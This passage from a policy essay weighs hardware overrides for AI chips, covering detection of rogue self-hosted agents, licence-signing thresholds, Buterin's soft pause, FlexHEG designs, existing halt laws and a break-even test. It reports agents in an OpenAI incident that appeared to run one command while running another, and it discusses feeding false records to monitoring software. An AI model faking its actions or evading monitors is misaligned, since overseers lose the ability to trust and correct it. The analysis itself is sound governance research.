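Checking 5,000 suspects properly needn't be expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse roughly 1,300 long transcripts and the message board, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, investigating every flagged agent would cost about $1.5 million per search. Obtaining the records would be much harder, since OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues theirs voluntarily.

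### What the detector would need to see

Internet providers can already see how much data a machine sends and where. That might reveal an agent contacting thousands of servers, but not always whether it was attacking them or comparing prices. Usage meters in the chip might show that a language model was running, but would reveal very little about what it was doing.

The most useful evidence would be the agent's commands and written reasoning, which OpenAI uses in its monitoring. On a private machine, those records could also contain the owner's emails, medical questions and business plans. To collect these records from 50 million agents, a government would have to require reporting software that owners couldn't remove.

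Malicious owners would try to feed that software false records. Some agents in the OpenAI incident did something similar without owning the machine. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot, but an owner with full control of the computer could make much better ones. Mass monitoring would therefore collect less reliable information from malicious owners than from people with nothing to hide.

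If the authorizer depended on a detector that read everyone's records, the override would also lose one of its main attractions, which is that it doesn't require watching what owners do.

Investigators could avoid most of this by starting from a victim's complaint. Suppose they trace an attack to an office with 20 self-hosted agents and know that one of them is responsible. If they used the same detector on those 20, more than 99% of its flags would be right, because one agent in 20 is dangerous instead of one in a million. They would need records from only one office, and a court could authorize the search. But the attack would already have begun, and the evidence might lead to the wrong office if the agent had worked through somebody else's computer.

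### When to give the order

Selective halts can be worthwhile even with a low success rate. Suppose each wrongful halt costs the owner $2,000 and each dangerous agent would otherwise do another $10 million of damage. Halting all the flagged agents would cost the owners of harmless agents $10 million and prevent about $475 million of damage. Supporters could reasonably accept that trade if the authorizer compensated those owners.

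The balance of costs and benefits looks worse if some of the harmless agents help run a clinic or a power station, or if the licences expire too late to prevent most of the damage. If each daily search produced 5,000 new false alarms and found no more dangerous agents, the costs would exceed the benefits in less than seven weeks.

A general halt requires a different calculation because everyone pays for it, whether or not the suspicion is right. If *p* is the probability that a halt would stop the attack, *D* is the damage it would still prevent and *C* is the cost of the halt, the order is worth giving only if

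*pD* > *C*

*D*, the damage a halt could still prevent, shrinks while officials wait for better evidence. Suppose an attack does $10 billion of damage a day for ten days, and a general halt costs $30 billion. If chips stopped at once, officials would need to be 30% sure to justify a halt on the first day and 60% sure after five days. After seven days, even if they were certain, the halt would cost at least as much as the damage it could prevent.

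Long licences make the choice harder. If licences lasted seven days and the attacker's chip was busy, officials would have to be at least 46% sure to justify a halt at the start, and after about three and a half days a halt would no longer be worth ordering. Five days after the agents first took its data, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system was responsible.

Officials would also have personal reasons to wait. If they stopped millions of computers and turned out to be wrong, everyone would know who had caused the disruption, but if they waited, they could say the evidence had been unclear. In June, OpenAI's staff decided against stopping a single test, even though stopping it would have cost the company very little. A minister deciding whether to halt a country's agents would have far more reason to hesitate.

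Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can quickly clear it. This is a sensible way to deal with hesitation inside a company, but it would be much harsher as public policy because most of the 5,000 owners in the false-alarm example could not prove within 30 minutes that their agents were harmless, especially if the alert came at night.

Some governments might act too soon instead. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted to know how emergency measures would affect society, but they said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if disruptive. Fear of a second attack could lead officials to order a general halt in the first few hours, when they would know least about who was responsible.

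## Can the power be limited enough to be worth having?

Few people who want an override would give a single official sole control of it. Most of the limits they propose would also make the override harder to use in a real emergency, because a rule that hinders a corrupt authorizer usually hinders an honest one too.

| Limit | Abuse it makes harder | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Several bodies share the keys | One official or thief acting alone | Too few holders may agree in time |
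| General halts only | Singling out a critic or rival | Defenders' agents stop too |
| Slowing instead of stopping | Cutting someone off completely | A patient attacker carries on |
| Exempting small devices | Shutting down homes and small offices | The attacker may be using a small device |
| Court approval | Halts without good grounds | Hours or days of delay |
| Automatic expiry | Emergency powers that never end | The attacker can wait |
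| Public logs | Secret halts | Attackers learn what the authorities know |
| Compensation | Careless halts | Officials may worry about the bill |

### Sharing the keys

Suppose seven independent bodies each hold a key, and a halt takes five of them. If there is a 5% chance that somebody bribes, hacks or takes over any one holder, the chance of capturing at least five is

21 × 0.05<sup>5</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 7 × 0.05<sup>6</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.000006

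The 21 is the number of ways to choose five holders from seven. The result is about 0.0006%, against 5% for a single holder.

Sharing the keys could also prevent a halt that everyone ought to want. If each of the seven holders has a 10% chance of being unavailable or unwilling, the halt will fail about 2.6% of the time because at least three of them won't take part. A single holder would fail 10% of the time, so on these figures the shared switch is more dependable as well as safer. Its main drawback is delay, since five bodies take longer to reach than one, and longer still if they insist on seeing the evidence.

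All this assumes that the holders are independent. Suppose instead that some of them answer to the same government, and that anyone who captures that government (again a 5% chance) controls all their keys.

| Holders under one government | Chance of a wrongful halt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 0.006% |
| 3 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 5% |

Each extra holder under that government raises the risk roughly tenfold, until with five the sharing achieves nothing.

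Holders in different countries may still use the same signing software. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in it that works against all seven holders, the chance of a wrongful halt is at least 1%, more than 1,600 times the chance with independent holders. The holders would therefore need different software suppliers as well as different governments.

### Halting chips by refusing to sign

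Under a licence scheme, the holders halt a chip by refusing to sign its next licence. If there are *n* holders and a licence needs *m* signatures, *n* − *m* + 1 refusals are enough. A rule that five of seven holders must sign each licence therefore lets any three of them halt the chip. Requiring five refusals for a halt would mean requiring only three signatures for a licence.

The table assumes the same 5% chance of capture, a 10% chance that a holder is offline when a licence is due, and a 10% chance that a holder keeps signing when it should refuse.

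| Signatures per licence | Refusals that halt a chip | Captured holders cause a halt | Offline holders cause a halt | Holders who keep signing block a needed halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 52% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0006% | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 1 | 30% | 52% | under 0.0001% |

The offline figures apply to every renewal. With daily licences and five signatures, the holders would miss about nine renewals a year, although chips could keep working through most of these by requesting a new licence well before the old one expired.

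Petrie recommends requiring several parties to cooperate to use the signing keys, so that someone who steals one key can't license chips. That is good advice for guarding against a secret data centre, but it makes wrongful halts easier, because any party whose signature is required can stop the chips by withholding it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a rule like the one in the top row for FlexHEG, the design that seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor. A licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused.

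This would protect anyone with one friend among the signers, whether a dissident, a small country or an attacker. If a country that wouldn't arrest the attacker held a key, it could keep the chip licensed, and the override would no longer work across borders.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also mentions the opposite rule, described earlier, in which all or most of the governments must sign. If all must sign, any one government could force a stop by refusing, much as any passenger can pull the emergency handle on a train. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of who can stop AI systems, reports that one British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018.

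A FlexHEG chip could also enforce rules about what it runs, and somebody has to approve changes to those rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every approving state must sign each change, so no group of states can rewrite the rules against a rival. Each version expires after perhaps three months, which forces owners to install the next one. But if the states can't agree on a next version, every chip could lock. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign so that everyone else's would lock.

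Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the states, perhaps a majority or even just one, extend the current version. But if one signature were enough, a state could cheat by agreeing to stricter rules in public and secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. A possible remedy is a signing device that numbers everything it signs, so that no state could approve two conflicting versions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

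*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, describes a design in which different kinds of update could need different approvers. The holders could then require three signatures for an ordinary renewal and all seven for a change to the rules. Under the same design, an update could change the rules for accepting later updates, so the holders could also agree to remove the limits.

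### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin's proposal would make selective halts impossible. In his essay *d/acc* (January 2025), he describes a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for dangerous AI. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Any one of the three could start a pause by refusing to sign.

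Buterin's weekly signatures would work in every machine, whereas each licence in Petrie's 2025 design works for only one circuit. Once one owner has the signatures, anyone can copy them, so the three bodies can't cut off one newspaper's machines while its rivals' keep running.

The bodies might instead send the signatures privately to a favoured few, such as an army. Buterin suggests that the chips could prevent this by also requiring a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a shared public record. He sees this as an advantage over a shutdown ordered by law, because lawmakers could easily exempt their armed forces.

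Buterin also argues that the override would do developers little harm until somebody used it. He expects hardware limits to keep working as AI methods change, because the quality of AI systems has depended heavily on computing power through several generations. He even welcomes the nuisance of going online for a signature every week, since it would make people resist extending the scheme to home computers. But he would turn to a pause only if making people legally liable for harm proved too weak. His ideas for liability include holding owners responsible if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe.

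The main drawback of a soft pause is that it also stops the agents defending everyone else. Suppose defenders run 1,000 agents on industrial hardware and 50 on home computers, while attackers run 10 on home computers. If a pause stopped all the industrial hardware, the defenders' advantage would fall from 105:1 to 5:1. The attackers would lose no agents, because Buterin deliberately leaves consumer hardware out of the pause.

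The pause fits the danger Buterin had in mind, a superintelligent system that needs enormous computing power to win a fast-moving fight against humans. It would reach only those self-hosted agents that run on industrial hardware. Buterin calls it a stopgap, since whatever a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop five years later.

All three bodies would also have to agree to end a pause. If each has a 5% risk of capture, there is a 14% chance that an attacker controls at least one of them and could keep the hardware off indefinitely. Making the signatures public would not prevent this.

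A narrower general halt would stop only the training of new models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set amount of computing. This would let defenders keep running their existing agents, but it would not stop a rogue agent that was already running.

### Slowing chips and sparing small ones

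Officials could also slow chips down instead of stopping them. If agents ran at a tenth of their usual speed, a clinic could still use them for its most urgent work, and an opposition party could still use them to write to its members.

Because slowing does less harm than a halt, officials could justify it on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, an attack does $100 billion of damage over ten days and a general halt costs $30 billion, so officials would need to be 30% sure that an immediate halt would work. If slowing cost $6 billion and could still prevent 80% of the damage, they would need to be only 7.5% sure. But they could follow this rule correctly and still be wrong more than nine times in ten. Slowing also does little against an agent that doesn't need to act quickly.

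Exempting small devices would protect home users and small offices, who are least able to fight a wrongful halt. Most proposals already leave out home computers. Petrie and colleagues would also let an AI chip fall back on a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights, when its licence ran out. Under it, the chip would run anything its owner liked if it could confirm that it belonged to a small enough group of chips with a slow enough connection to the outside.

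Exempting small numbers of chips would remove much of the power to silence people, but also much of the power to stop a self-hosted agent. Five A100s can hold a compressed 552-billion-parameter model, so even an exemption for a handful of chips could cover a serious attacker. Petrie and colleagues accept this, and consider restricting small-scale computing largely futile because people intent on harm can practically always get some unrestricted chips. If they are right, an override can't be a reliable backstop against the smaller self-hosted agents.

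The baseline could also include jobs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a named model with named safeguards. Hospitals and security teams could then keep approved agents running while everything else stopped, which is the most promising answer to the main objection to a general halt. But nobody could withdraw the approval if the model later proved dangerous, or reliably fix a flaw in the baseline on chips already in use. The chip would also have to identify what it was running, which is much harder than checking a licence.

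### Who can order a halt today

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. Three of those, in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system while it is running. None of the instruments in force covers the chips.

| Place | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|
| European Union | Regulators can have a system or model withdrawn or recalled, but they can't use the stop function that high-risk systems must have |
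| South Korea | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam | The responsible state agencies, after a serious incident |
| China | Regulators can suspend a service if its provider won't correct a violation or the case is serious |
| United States | Nobody, under any law specific to AI. The Commerce Department relied on export controls in June 2026 |

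South Korea's law comes closest to giving a government power over self-hosted agents, because it lets an agency demand a shutdown from users as well as companies. A malicious user would ignore the demand. Perez doubts the power would work in any real emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no dedicated institution exists to use it.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI systems had harmed people or nearly done so. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Where somebody could in principle have stopped an agentic system, they usually lacked the technical means, not the legal authority. This gives some support to building switches as well as writing laws. But agentic incidents were rare in the data, and the category included self-driving cars and patrol robots, so they are weak evidence about software on a private computer.

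Many existing rules leave a company to judge whether its own system has become dangerous enough to stop. Perez thinks expiring licences could partly solve this, because the chip stops unless somebody approves a renewal. How well that works would depend on who approves renewals and what evidence they have.

### Courts, deadlines, logs and compensation

Perez proposes a new emergency power over the infrastructure that agents use, such as cloud servers. An order would have to name the activity it would stop, give reasons and state the conditions for resuming service. It would expire after a short period unless officials proved again that it was necessary, and the people affected could get a prompt review. An authorizer could follow the same rules, though licensed chips make some of them harder to apply.

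Requiring a judge's approval would stop officials from halting a critic's chips without good grounds, at least in countries where judges are independent. The usual objection is that this takes time. Regulators in most fields can order a stop first and defend it in court afterwards, and the House kill-switch bill takes the same approach. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before anyone had established the cause. But a licence scheme gives a judge time to rule first. With one-day licences on busy chips, a decision to halt a chip would come an average of 12 hours before its next renewal, and a judge who ruled before the renewal would cause no extra delay.

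An owner who won in court might still be unable to use the chip. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension, so the government withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt. An authorizer could likewise lose a case and then refuse the next licence on slightly different grounds. One remedy would be to give the court its own key, so that it could license the chip directly. Anyone who stole that key could use it only to keep chips running.

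An automatic deadline doesn't work by itself either. When an ordinary ban expires, people can resume what they were doing, but a halted chip stays off until somebody signs a new licence. A court with a key could enforce the deadline, but attackers would know how long to wait.

The order grounding the 737 MAX set no end date. American regulators lifted it 20 months later and required airlines to make specified changes to each plane before it flew again. Keeping a restriction in place until the problem is fixed is better than setting a fixed deadline when a repair exists, but nobody can repair an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

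Lawmakers could also make the whole power lapse unless they renewed it every few years. But chips already sold would still need licences, so they would stop working if the authorizer closed. In Petrie's main design, the authorizer could give up its power by publishing its private key, which would let owners license their own chips, but it couldn't take the key back if an emergency came later.

A public log of halts would show whether the authorizer was mostly stopping one party's chips. Owners know when their own chips have stopped, so somebody would probably notice a halt missing from the log. It would be harder to detect the authorizer secretly licensing its friends' chips during a general halt. Petrie and colleagues point out that an authorizer can prove it issued a licence by producing it, but that proving it didn't issue one is more difficult. An authorizer wrongly accused of secret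 licensing might therefore be unable to clear itself. Publishing the log could warn attackers, but the owner of a halted chip would already know about the halt, and the authorizer could delay entries that might help anyone else.

Compensation would help owners recover from a mistaken halt and give the authorizer a reason to check its evidence. It would hardly deter a government that wanted to silence someone, because taxpayers would pay. It might also deter officials from ordering a halt when they should, since paying 50 million owners $600 each would cost $30 billion.

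Many of the losses would also fall on people who didn't own a halted chip. Perez cites a study's estimate that the drilling suspension eliminated roughly 60,000 jobs along the Gulf Coast. A halt could similarly hurt the customers, suppliers and staff of businesses that rely on agents.

### The break-even test

Even with limits, an override could cause disasters as well as prevent them. It is worth having if

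*r* × *q* × *L* > *a* × *M* + *c*

where

- *r* is the yearly chance of a disaster that only the override could stop
- *q* is the chance that it would work
- *L* is the loss it would avert
- *a* is the yearly chance of a wrongful mass halt
- *M* is the loss from such a halt
- *c* is the yearly cost of running the scheme.

Suppose *r* is 0.1%, *q* is 20%, *a* is 1% and *c* is small enough to ignore. Then *r* × *q* is 0.0002, and *L* has to be more than 50 times *M*. If limits on the power reduced *a* to 0.1%, *L* would only have to be more than five times *M*. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has reliable figures for any of them. The next table shows how many times *M* the averted loss must be for other values, with *q* still at 20%.

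| Yearly chance of a disaster only the override could stop | Wrongful halt: 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If a wrongful mass halt cost $30 billion, the earlier figure for a general halt, an override that had to avert 50 times that cost would need to prevent a $1.5 trillion disaster. A severe pandemic could easily cost more than that, but the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, one of the most expensive on record, did about $10 billion of damage.

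A *q* of 20% may be too high. In the earlier coverage example, the override could reach 40% of dangerous agents after five years, so *q* would be 20% if it stopped half of those in time. But *r* includes only disasters that nothing else could stop, and most of those would probably involve malicious owners. The override could reach only 13% of those owners' agents. If it stopped half of those in time, *q* would be 6.5%, and *L* would have to be about 150 times *M*.

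Even a small running cost matters, because with *r* × *q* at 0.0002, each dollar a year spent on the scheme requires another $5,000 of averted loss. If the world spends $200 billion a year on the chips concerned and the override adds 0.5% to their price, the scheme costs $1 billion a year. *L* would then have to exceed $5 trillion, before counting any wrongful halts.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a sealed design with duplicate parts could still be viable even with a 10% increase in cost. On the same spending, that increase would come to $20 billion a year and require *L* to exceed $100 trillion, nearly the world's annual output. But emergency halts shouldn't be charged with the full cost, because FlexHEG chips would also help countries check that others were keeping to AI treaties.

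A single value for *M* also combines malfunctions, the most likely cause of a mass halt, with halts that help plotters seize a country, where the harm could last for decades. Suppose a malfunction has a 1% chance each year and costs $30 billion, while a halt that enables a coup has a 0.01% chance and costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $300 million a year from malfunctions and $1 billion a year from coups, even though coups are 100 times less likely.

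The test leaves out selective wrongful halts, such as those against a newspaper or a rival business. Their expected harm should be added to *a* × *M* on the right-hand side. So should the harm that republicans see in a power even when nobody has used it, if anyone can quantify that harm.

If *c* is small, a limit makes the override easier to justify whenever it reduces the expected harm from wrongful halts by a larger proportion than it reduces *q*. Requiring five of seven independent holders to agree on a halt easily meets this test, because it removes nearly all the risk of capture and reduces *q* by less than 3%. Letting any one of the seven keep a chip running would reduce the tiny remaining risk further, but it would cut *q* by about half. Exempting small devices would probably fail the test if the override were meant to stop self-hosted agents, since it could reduce *q* almost to zero.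 The same exemption could pass if the override were meant only to stop rogue data centres.
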